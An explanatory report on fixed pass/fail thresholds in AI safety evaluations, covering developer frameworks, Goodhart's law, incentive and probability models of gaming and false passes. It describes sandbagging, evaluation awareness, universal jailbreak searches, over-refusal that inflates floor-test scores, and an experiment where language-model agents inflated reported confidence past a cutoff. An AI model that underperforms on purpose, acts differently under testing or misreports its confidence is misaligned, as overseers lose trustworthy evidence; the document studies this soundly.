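# How fixed pass/fail thresholds in AI safety evaluations affect training, fine-tuning and reporting

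## What a fixed threshold in a safety evaluation is

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm and whether the protections around it hold. Many of these tests compare the result with a fixed number. For example, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set a limit in a framework dated 30 December 2025 for a set of benign and restricted biology and chemistry questions. The company had assembled the set with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. If the set held 1,000 restricted questions, xAI could deploy a model that answered 49 of them but not one that answered 50.

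A cutoff is a number, like this one, that is set before testing and has different consequences for scores on either side of it. The fiftieth answer adds almost nothing to the danger a model poses, but it changes what the developer may do with the model. This gives the developer a reason to care about that answer far more than its content warrants.

Not every release decision depends on a published number. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives no figure for that bar. xAI dropped its own numbers six months after the December framework. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 bases release on risk tiers, a safety margin and "an overall judgment based on all the available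 evidence" (xAI, 2026).

### From a risk in words to a number

Setting a cutoff is the last in a series of choices that starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help. For biological weapons, xAI divided the work into stages (ideation, design, building, testing), and outside experts helped it identify the steps on which its models should give no detailed help. These include getting around supply controls, acquiring listed pathogens, and using certain laboratory methods.

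In principle a developer could set its limit on harm itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one route of attack, *j*, as

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_{\text{success},j} \times h_j$$

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm that a success does. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all routes. The arithmetic is easy and the inputs are not. For cyberattacks the calculation starts from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global damage, with a 90 percent interval running from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the attack volumes and success rates that Anterola and colleagues then add are, by their own account, illustrative. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support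 a number at all. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, expect the same trouble with rare or novel catastrophes generally: the estimates may yield a very broad plausible range and no clear line.

So most developers put their limit on an ability instead. A capability threshold describes in words something a model might be able to do that would, under the developer's own rule, call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, compares the biological thresholds of six member companies and finds that they all describe, with slight variations, a model that significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

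Nearly every word of that requires a decision about what it means. Companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but none of these has an agreed size. They also differ on what to compare the model with. In the versions that the Forum collected in May 2025, OpenAI measured against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against whatever research and tools are publicly available. If the baseline moves forward each year, each new model can seem to add little to what people already have, even as the absolute amount of help models give keeps growing. A frozen baseline avoids this problem but becomes less like the conditions a real attacker would face. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

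Next, someone has to choose tests that stand in for the ability. A companion report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes the usual options. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may test no further. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts think attackers are held back by lacking, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. In a threat simulation, which comes closest to the harm itself, novices attempt a simulated version of a core part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. More realistic tests take more time and expert labour. All of these tests are still only stand-ins, because a model can know a lot of virology without removing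 a novice's need for a laboratory and dangerous materials, and a test aimed at the wrong bottleneck could reassure people without good reason.

A fair score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused the questions, or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Forum advises testers to find out which explanation is right. A checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) may also do badly on a benchmark only because nobody has fine-tuned it yet. Elicitation has no natural end point, so testers have to decide when to stop.

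Testers then compute a quantity, called the metric, from the answers. xAI's metric, the answer rate, depends on who wrote the questions, what counts as an answer, and whether the questioner uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's protections. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on an earlier version of the rule with the same wording, points out that xAI did not specify whether the rate applies with jailbreaks. A model that passes on plain questions could fail badly when jailbreaks are used.

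Where xAI set the cutoff, it gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20 over 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. In an earlier draft from February, xAI (2025) listed a test of practical virology skills with a placeholder threshold, "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to a reference score of 22.1 percent for the average expert virologist. Tying the threshold to human experts gives it some meaning, but leaves open how far below an expert a model should stay and whether danger begins when a model matches experts on written questions. By December the test was still on xAI's list of benchmarks, but without a number. The framework's only other numerical condition for release was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, so a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have met it. MASK compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie.

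Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors in estimating risk and in reducing it. A margin for measurement error in particular is called a guard band, and it makes the score needed to pass stricter than the level the developer regards as acceptable.

Developers then have to draw a conclusion from the score. They usually want a rule-out, a finding that the model has not reached the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum considers a single test unlikely to settle this and advises developers to weigh several together, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. A framework may therefore set a precise number for each of five tests and still have no rule for a model that passes four of them.

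The last link is the consequence of reaching the threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and requires them even during development for a model that reaches its Critical threshold. Developers also use judgement at this stage. xAI said the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, were not a serious concern because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the MASK rule contained no exception for intended use.

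### Ceiling tests and floor tests

A model passes a ceiling test by scoring low. xAI's draft would have set a ceiling of 15 percent on a virology test. A model scoring below that would have counted as not dangerous in that respect, while a higher score would have left the developer with more to do. A model passes a floor test by scoring high, for example by refusing a large enough share of harmful requests. The developer therefore gains from a low score on a ceiling test and a high score on a floor test.

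Whether a threshold is a ceiling or a floor depends partly on how the score is recorded, since answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions is the same as refusing more than 19 in 20. The more substantive difference is in what the test measures. A developer does well on a test of dangerous capability if its model is weak or looks weak, and on a test of safeguards if the model's protections are strong or look strong. xAI's answer-rate rule sets a ceiling, but it tests safeguards, because a developer meets it by strengthening refusals rather than by making the model know less.

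In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a frontier model should be able to withstand. Some developer already defends against each of them in a deployed product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* explains that FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber. This threshold applies to attacks rather than models, and an attack that works on 74 percent of requests doesn't count as universal. A model's score is the estimated cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, and a higher cost is better. For Grok 4.5, $58 was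 enough to find an attack that worked in every domain. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI says that meeting its threshold does not certify a model as secure. The test used a representative set of attacks, and the headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Weak attacks make a poorly defended model look secure, just as weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look incapable. The scores move in opposite directions, but both errors favor the developer.

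Another weakness specific to floor tests is that a model can do well on them by refusing everything. Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, does not lower the score on a test that contains only harmful ones. xAI's question set included benign questions that could have exposed over-refusal, but the company applied its cutoff only to the restricted questions.

The two kinds of test often come one after the other, because a model that fails a ceiling test may go on to a floor test. If a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, most frameworks still let it release the model once the safeguards are good enough, and some require a second assessment of the remaining risk at that point. A developer close to a capability threshold can therefore reach release either by showing that the model falls short of the threshold, or by accepting that it does not and showing that the safeguards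 work.

### Training-compute thresholds

Ceiling and floor tests both measure what a model does. A training-compute threshold is based only on the amount of calculation used to train the model, and it determines which developers have to test. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to pose systemic risk. Exceeding the threshold doesn't mean the model has failed a test, but it does require the developer to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its risks.

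Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common first filter for models that need more oversight. The EU uses it, as did the United States in Executive Order 14110, which the government rescinded in January 2025. Regulators can apply this filter before anyone has run an evaluation, which is its appeal. The Frontier Model Forum calls compute relatively straightforward to measure but an imperfect proxy, because more compute does not always mean more risk. Raman and colleagues, however, find no standard method for measuring it. Compute thresholds also create a different incentive from test-score thresholds, because a developer near a compute threshold can change the size of a training run. Whether any developers have done so is a separate question from how they behave near a test-score threshold.

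### Who sets the thresholds

AI developers usually set the thresholds themselves. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and four more joined later. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the latest count. It found twelve published policies, of which all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's contain capability thresholds.

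Nine policies have capability thresholds, but most of these thresholds are verbal rather than numerical, and Microsoft states that it prefers qualitative ones for their flexibility. METR names two policies, xAI's and Magic's, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Seven of the twelve policies commit the developer to eliciting a model's full capabilities, and a comparison of METR's lists shows that xAI's and Magic's are also the only two policies with capability thresholds but no such commitment. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the combination is awkward because a numerical ceiling means little if the developer has not promised to try hard to get the model to reach it.

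The law has begun to require AI developers to set thresholds, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 is mandatory for large frontier developers. They must write, publish and comply with a framework, including the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets the level of catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must themselves translate these amounts of harm into test scores, through the whole chain described above.

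Anterola and colleagues object that the results are ad hoc and hard to compare, and that outsiders often cannot check them because companies rely on internal tests. Developers can also withdraw what they have set. Anthropic left its cyber threshold undetermined in one version of its policy and dropped the category in the next, in February 2026. By contrast, FAR.AI is an outside body and chose the attacks, the threshold and the models for its standard. But no release depends on the outcome, and FAR.AI can only suggest uses such as public procurement. Usually, the company that words the threshold also picks the test, elicits the model's capabilities, sets the numerical cutoff and interprets the result, and it bears the consequences if the model fails.

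### Where a cutoff can act

A cutoff can change what happens at three points. The earliest is training and tuning, when a developer chooses data, teaches the model to refuse and decides which checkpoint to ship. Some influence at this stage is intended. If a cutoff on harmful answers leads a company to train a model that actually withholds help with weapons, the cutoff has worked. Gaming means that the score improves more than the property it should measure. Incentive models address who would have reason to game a cutoff. Controlled experiments can show what happens when researchers tune a model toward one safety test and then try it on a held-out test, whose items were not used in the tuning.

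During testing, a developer decides how hard to try to elicit the behaviour or ability being tested, how many times to run the test and whether to rerun it after a fail. Probability calculations can show how often chance and retesting will produce a false pass, meaning a pass for a model whose true rate or ability is on the failing side of the threshold. They cannot show how often developers retest, which is known mainly from the developers' own documents. The model's behaviour may also contribute to false passes. xAI conceded in its December framework that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test environment. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

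A fixed threshold may also affect which results a company reports, how it describes a score close to the threshold, and how firmly it states that a risk is ruled out. Developers' documents are the direct evidence on these choices. With enough published scores, statisticians can also look for clustering, where unusually many results fall just on the passing side of a threshold and correspondingly few just on the failing side. Pass/fail rules in other fields provide evidence on all three points, with many more cases, but the people and firms under those rules face different tests and penalties from AI developers.

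## Incentive models: whose behaviour a cutoff changes, and by how much

An incentive model predicts which developers would change their behaviour, and how, from what each would gain by passing a test and what it would have to spend to pass. These models are based on assumptions, not on observations of what AI companies do. The idea behind most of them began as a remark about central banking.

### Goodhart's law

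In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a later version of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A model's refusal rate, for instance, may stop being a fair guide to how well it withholds dangerous help once a release date depends on it.

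*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting on a proxy can miss the true goal. In its formal model, a regulator who cannot observe the true goal *G* applies a cutoff to a proxy *M*, admitting everything for which *M* is at least *c*. Its examples involve wind gauges, school tests and bounties for dead cobras, but each variant has a counterpart in safety testing.

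In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer runs a refusal test on twenty checkpoints and ships the one with the best score. If the test's random error is as large as the real differences between checkpoints, a checkpoint that scores ten points above the mean is, on average, only five points better than the mean, even if nobody cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the test is can adjust the score downward. These views are compatible, because adjusting the score corrects the estimate without making the checkpoint any safer.

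Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a score beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Between refusal rates of 60 and 90 percent, for example, a higher rate may well indicate a safer model. But a developer who pushes the rate to 99.9 percent may end up with a model that refuses every question containing the word "virus", including homework questions, and still answers a dangerous question that avoids the word.

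The causal variant occurs when someone changes the score without changing what used to produce it. Models that withhold dangerous help often begin with an apology, so a grader might count apologies as refusals. If the developer then trains the model to apologise, it can apologise and still give the dangerous instructions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example from ordinary training. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, so a reward model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer, may give higher scores for length itself. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

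Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. A developer that knows the cutoff can train on the test's questions or, on a ceiling test, make little effort to elicit the dangerous ability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case that closely fits release rules, in which the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the score. They call it the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An AI model could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and it warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones. A company that sets the cutoff for its own model is both regulator and regulated, and the causal and adversarial variants may then differ only in whether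 the company acts knowingly.

Pushing a measure too far can do nothing for the goal, or it can harm the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. These results apply to optimisation without limit, whereas a cutoff stops rewarding the developer once the score reaches *c*. This suggests that a cutoff should distort less overall than a leaderboard, where a higher score always helps, and that its distortions should be concentrated near *c*.

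### The basic cutoff model

A small calculation shows which developers would respond to a cutoff and by how much. Suppose an AI model has a true score *s* on a floor test scored out of 100. The developer gains *B* if the reported score reaches the cutoff *c*, and nothing otherwise. It can raise the score by *a* points through genuine improvement, at a cost of *a*², and by *b* points through gaming, at a cost of 0.25*b*². By either method, each extra point costs more than the one before, as it would if developers fixed the easiest failures first. These figures are illustrative.

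The developer wants the cheapest way to close the gap:

$$\min_{a,b}\; a^2 + 0.25b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = c - s$$

At the cheapest mix, the last point costs the same by either route, because otherwise the developer could save money by switching a little effort from one to the other. The last genuine point costs 2*a* and the last gamed point 0.5*b*, so *b* = 4*a*. One fifth of the gap closes through genuine improvement and four fifths through gaming, at a total cost of

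$$\left(\frac{c-s}{5}\right)^2 + 0.25\left(\frac{4(c-s)}{5}\right)^2 = 0.2(c-s)^2$$

The developer tries if this is less than *B*, which means that the gap must be smaller than √(5*B*).

Suppose the benefit of passing, *B*, is 16 and the cutoff, *c*, is 80. A developer whose model has a true score of 75 makes one point of genuine improvement and adds four points by gaming the evaluation, spending 5 to gain 16. The model's true score is now 76, but its reported score is 80, so it receives a false pass. The largest gap worth closing is √80, or about 8.9 points, so developers whose models have true scores below about 71 do not try to pass.

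Suppose there is one AI model at every whole-number score from 60 to 90, and the eight models from 72 to 79 all move up to the pass mark of 80. Nine models then have a reported score of 80, none have scores from 72 to 79, and the rest of the distribution is unchanged. Measurement error would blur this pattern in real data. Even a clear cluster at 80 would show only that developers aim for the pass mark, since a smaller cluster would also appear if gaming were impossible and every developer closed its gap honestly.

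A pass mark of 80 gives a developer who scores 80 no reason to reach 81. If safeguards hurt business, perhaps because refusals annoy customers, a developer who scores 85 has a reason to loosen them until the score drops to 80.

Higher stakes bring in more developers but leave the mix alone. If *B* rises from 16 to 64, the range doubles to 17.9 points, and developers still game four points for each one they earn. The mix changes when gaming becomes more expensive:

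| Cost of gaming *b* points | Genuine share of the gain | Lowest true score from which a developer tries | What happens at a true score of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25*b*² | 1/5 | 71.1 | 1 point genuine, 4 gamed, cost 5 |
| *b*² | 1/2 | 74.3 | 2.5 genuine, 2.5 gamed, cost 12.5 |
| 4*b*² | 4/5 | 75.5 | developer does not try (cost would be 20) |
| gaming impossible | all | 76.0 | developer does not try (cost would be 25) |

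As gaming gets harder, each developer that tries to pass makes more genuine improvement, but fewer developers try. If true scores are spread evenly below the cutoff, these two effects cancel exactly. When a share *k* of the score increase is genuine, closing the gap costs *k*(*c* − *s*)², so developers try only if their gap is at most √(*B*/*k*), and their genuine improvement adds up to *B*/2 whatever the value of *k*. On these assumptions, stricter policing of gaming makes scores more accurate and reduces false passes but does not increase total safety. To increase it, a regulator would have to make passing more valuable or genuine improvement cheaper. With other cost curves or an uneven spread, the two effects would still oppose each other but might not cancel exactly.

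Ceiling tests for dangerous capabilities are likely to produce more gaming relative to genuine change, because genuine change means making the AI model less capable, which may lose the developer sales. If this makes genuine change four times as expensive, at 4*a*², the cheapest mix has sixteen gamed points for each genuine one. The range of developers that try to pass shrinks only from 8.9 points to 8.2.

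The prediction that developers mix the two routes depends on the assumption that each extra point costs more than the last. If the cost per point were constant, a developer would use only the cheaper route. The calculation also assumes that the developer can't change the cutoff. In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a firm can spend money on genuine quality, on benchmark-specific optimisation, or on influencing how the benchmark weights its items. The return on influence grows with the stakes and with how open the benchmark's design is to private pressure. An AI developer that sets its own cutoff has the most direct form of influence. If it lowers the cutoff from 80 to 75, its model can pass without any improvement or gaming.

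### Setting the cutoff to allow for gaming

The closest published work to this calculation is on strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects can alter the data about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player, Contestant, then decides whether to change the data Jury will see. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home because that number predicts success, but books are cheap, so parents can buy them just to raise the count.

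Jury can anticipate this and set a stricter rule. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), Jury wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 50, and sorts people perfectly by publishing a cutoff of 52. The same method works in the cutoff model. Developers will raise a score by up to 8.9 points when *B* is 16, so a regulator who wants to admit only models with true scores above 80 could publish a cutoff of 88.9.

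This correction imposes costs even on developers of safe models. One whose model has a true score of 81 would have to spend 12.6 to reach the new cutoff. The regulator also has to know how much developers gain by passing, because one with four times as much to gain could still get a model with a true score of about 71 past the new cutoff. Developers' costs may differ too. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers as having different abilities to turn investment into particular capabilities, so two companies with the same score and the same cutoff may respond differently.

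Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified spam more accurately than a standard one even with only a little gaming, though they modelled the spammers' reactions rather than observing them. Their theory assumes that Contestant knows the rule exactly, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption.

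For safety testing, the larger problem is that Jury aims to classify Contestant only by its original data. A pupil who reads the new books is therefore treated the same as one who leaves them unread. A safety regulator should want real improvements in AI models, and a rule that treats every change as gaming may discourage some of them.

### What the test does not cover

So far the developer has had one score to raise, but real safety work covers much more than any test measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, some of them hard to measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, paying for the measured one draws effort away from the rest. They offered this as one reason an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

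Suppose a safety team has ten months before a release. It would normally spend five months on harmful requests in chat and five on misuse of the model as an agent with access to tools. The release test covers only chat, and reaching the cutoff takes eight months, which leaves two for agents. The test score goes up, but the model may be safer or more dangerous overall, depending on which kind of misuse matters more. Making the chat test more precise would not show whether the model is safer overall.

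This trade-off arises only if safety work on chat competes with safety work on agents. A filter on the model's outputs might protect against misuse in both settings, in which case a cutoff on chat would help with agents too. A company that can quickly hire more safety staff also faces less of a trade-off. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to attach smaller consequences to any single score. xAI's switch in June 2026 from numerical limits to an overall judgement moves in that direction, whatever the company's reasons, but it also gives outsiders less to check.

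*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies a principal–agent model to AI benchmarks. A designer chooses how much weight each item gets, and a laboratory decides where to invest. The designer tries to maximise the social value of the resulting improvements minus the laboratory's costs, including the cost of bearing the risk of a noisy score. The benchmark score is a weighted sum, so another point on an item counts as much for a weak model as for a strong one. A cutoff instead rewards only the point that brings the score up to the threshold.

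Developers can also start gaming evaluations without planning to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers that begin with a rough idea of what each benchmark rewards and revise it when their scores differ from their predictions. Scores outpaced user satisfaction when the benchmarks weighted abilities differently than users did, and providers also learned that spending aimed at benchmarks raised scores faster. The simulation is about user satisfaction rather than safety, but a safety team that keeps whatever raises its test score could likewise learn that aiming at the test raises the score faster.

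### Two formal results from 2026

One way to game a benchmark is to include its data in training. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analyse this as election fraud. Each dataset is a voter that ranks the AI models, and training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to move one candidate up. They prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard both when models are ranked by Borda count, which gives points for a model's position on each dataset, and when they are ranked by mean win rate, the average share of models that a model matches or beats. NP-hard means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly.

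NP-hardness is a worst-case result and offers weak protection in practice. Gordienko and colleagues computed exact answers for two real benchmarks with standard software. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the median model would have to be trained on 16 subjects to rank first under a plain average and on 44.5 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, it would have to be trained on 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under mean win rate. They assumed that training on a task raises its score to 100 percent and harms nothing else, so actual gaming would probably take more work.

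A fixed cutoff on an average score lacks even this protection, because the developer has no rivals to overtake. The developer can pass with the least training by using the method Gordienko and colleagues give for plain averages, which is to train on the tests with the most room for improvement until the average reaches the cutoff. If an AI model scores 75 on each of 57 tests and needs an average of 80, training it to score 100 on 12 of them is enough.

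The other result concerns hard cutoffs directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, study groups of AI agents that report how confident they are in their work. A coordinator uses only the most confident, so an agent may gain by exaggerating. One possible deterrent is a Brier score, which penalises an agent by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. For an agent that exaggerates by *d*, the expected penalty is *ηd*², where *η* sets its strength. If selection is worth *b*, exaggerating pays whenever

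$$b > \eta d^2$$

This has the same form as the condition *B* > 0.2(*c* − *s*)² in the cutoff model. Crossing the threshold brings the whole gain at once, while the penalty for a small step is tiny. A heavier penalty narrows the range in which manipulation is worthwhile, but some range next to the threshold always remains as long as selection has value and the penalty is finite.

Zhou and colleagues generated 50 artificial cases in which an agent's honest confidence was within 0.035 of the cutoff. A case was eligible if the honest report fell short and a permitted report would cross the cutoff. A program then calculated the most profitable report. Crossing was the best choice in 100 percent of eligible cases when selection was the only reward, and in 28 percent when the Brier penalty was added. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated settings, which give selection a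 value of 1 and the penalty a strength of 1. Under those settings, a lie of 0.035 would reduce the payoff by only about 0.001, so nearly every eligible agent should cross. The paper states no other scale for this test. The direction of the result follows from the inequality, but the 28 percent should not serve as an estimate of how well such penalties work.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the choice to real language models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 web-search queries. When the stated payoff depended only on selection, 95.8 percent of eligible agents raised their confidence past the cutoff. None of the same agents did so when they were simply asked for their confidence again. The Brier penalty reduced the share to 51.6 percent. The experiment supports the general prediction about hard cutoffs, but because the agents were reporting confidence under explicitly stated payoffs,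 it doesn't provide a rate for companies deciding whether to release a product.

### Reputation, staff and liability

The basic cutoff model omits some reasons companies have to care about safety, and some of these, such as reputation, would change its predictions considerably. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that outsiders expose any gaming, and that the developer would then lose 120. This adds an expected loss of 12 to the ordinary cost of gaming. With *B* still at 16, developers of models above about 76.1 close the gap honestly, those between 75.5 and 76.1 still game, and those below 75.5 give up. A moderate risk of exposure therefore removes nearly all the gaming. But reputation can also encourage gaming, because a company may gain standing from a good score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* lists reputation among the stakes that give firms a reason to influence benchmarks.

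The prediction that only the cutoff matters holds less well when a company's staff care about safety. If the company values each point of real safety at 2 for its own sake, it will improve its model by one point even with no cutoff, whether the model scores 40 or 95. Staff who care about safety can also refuse to game a test, or can tell outsiders about the gaming, which makes gaming harder and riskier. Their influence is likely to be weakest when a release is late and the model is two points short of the cutoff.

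Liability depends on the harm a model does after release, so it reflects the model's actual safety rather than its test score. A developer that expects to pay for harm gains less when an unsafe model passes than when a safe one does. This deterrent is limited for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If courts accepted a passed test as evidence of reasonable care, liability would also make passing more valuable and again encourage developers to aim for the cutoff.

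## Probability calculations: sampling error and repeated testing

In the incentive models, developers crossed the cutoff because they benefited from doing so. A score can also cross the cutoff by chance, without anyone trying to game the test, and this is more likely to happen at least once when a developer tests several versions of a model. How often it happens follows from ordinary probability theory.

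In an example test of 500 harmful prompts, a grader marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the model passes if at most 5 answers (1 percent) are unsafe. The prompts represent a much larger population of requests that people might make. The test can only estimate the model's true unsafe rate, which is the share of answers that would be unsafe across that whole population.

### The chance of a false pass

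Suppose the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent of one another. Then the number of unsafe answers, *X*, has a binomial distribution, and the chance of passing is

$$P(X \le 5) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{500}{k} p^k (1-p)^{500-k}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which *k* of the 500 answers are unsafe. The other two factors give the chance that those *k* answers are unsafe and all the rest are safe. A model with a true rate of 2 percent, twice the limit, gives 10 unsafe answers on average. Its chances of giving exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.004, 0.04, 0.21, 0.72, 1.83 and 3.71 percent, which add up to a 6.5 percent chance of a false pass, or about one test in fifteen.

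Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, all with a true rate of 2 percent, tests each on 500 fresh prompts, and may release any that passes. Each fails with probability 0.935, so all ten fail with probability 0.935¹⁰, or 0.51. The chance that at least one passes is 49 percent.

| True unsafe rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95.8% | over 99.9% |
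| 1% | 61.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 23.9% | 94% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 3% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Safe models can also fail by chance. A model exactly at the limit fails 38 percent of the time, and one with half the permitted rate fails 4 percent. A developer who asks for a second test may well be right that the first result was bad luck. But if developers retest only after a fail, unsafe models get more chances to pass, and models that passed by luck keep their pass.

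The chance of a false pass depends heavily on what the developer does with a failed result. For a model with a true rate of 2 percent, the chance over two rounds is 12.6 percent if the developer discards a failed first result and starts again with 500 new prompts. The chance falls to 6.8 percent if the developer instead keeps the first 500 answers, adds 500 new ones and applies the 1 percent limit to all 1,000.

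The share of passes that are false also depends on how many of the checkpoints are good. Suppose one checkpoint in ten has a true rate of 1 percent and the other nine have 2 percent. Each good checkpoint is far more likely to pass, but good checkpoints are so rare that almost half of all passes are false.

### Why the chosen checkpoint looks safer than it is

Among ten checkpoints that each have a true unsafe-answer rate of 2 percent, the best one gives 5.5 unsafe answers on average, or 1.1 percent. Its lower rate is due entirely to chance, which makes this another example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. On a fresh test, the same checkpoint will give 10 unsafe answers on average and fail 93.5 percent of the time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the test error of a model chosen this way understates its true error, sometimes substantially.

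Researchers routinely and openly score several checkpoints of a model and keep the best one. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites PyTorch, a widely used programming library, whose official example code scores the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one set of questions and reported its accuracy on the same set.

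Selection affects scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Some companies could test several variants there privately and publish only the score of their final choice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this and found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site confirmed that submitting several variants can raise the best score even when the underlying models are identical.

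### Standard errors and prompts that come in groups

A standard error is the usual measure of how far a score would vary from one sample of prompts to another. AI developers long published scores without one, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate it for language models. For answers marked 0 or 1, with an average score of *s̄* on *n* questions, the formula is

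$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

If a model gives 5 unsafe answers in 500, its measured unsafe rate of 1 percent has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Miller's 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.1 to 1.9 percent and so excludes a true rate of 2 percent. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 percent and includes it. The two differ because Miller's formula relies on an approximation that is poor when there are only a handful of unsafe answers. The formula therefore works worst for safety tests with limits near zero.

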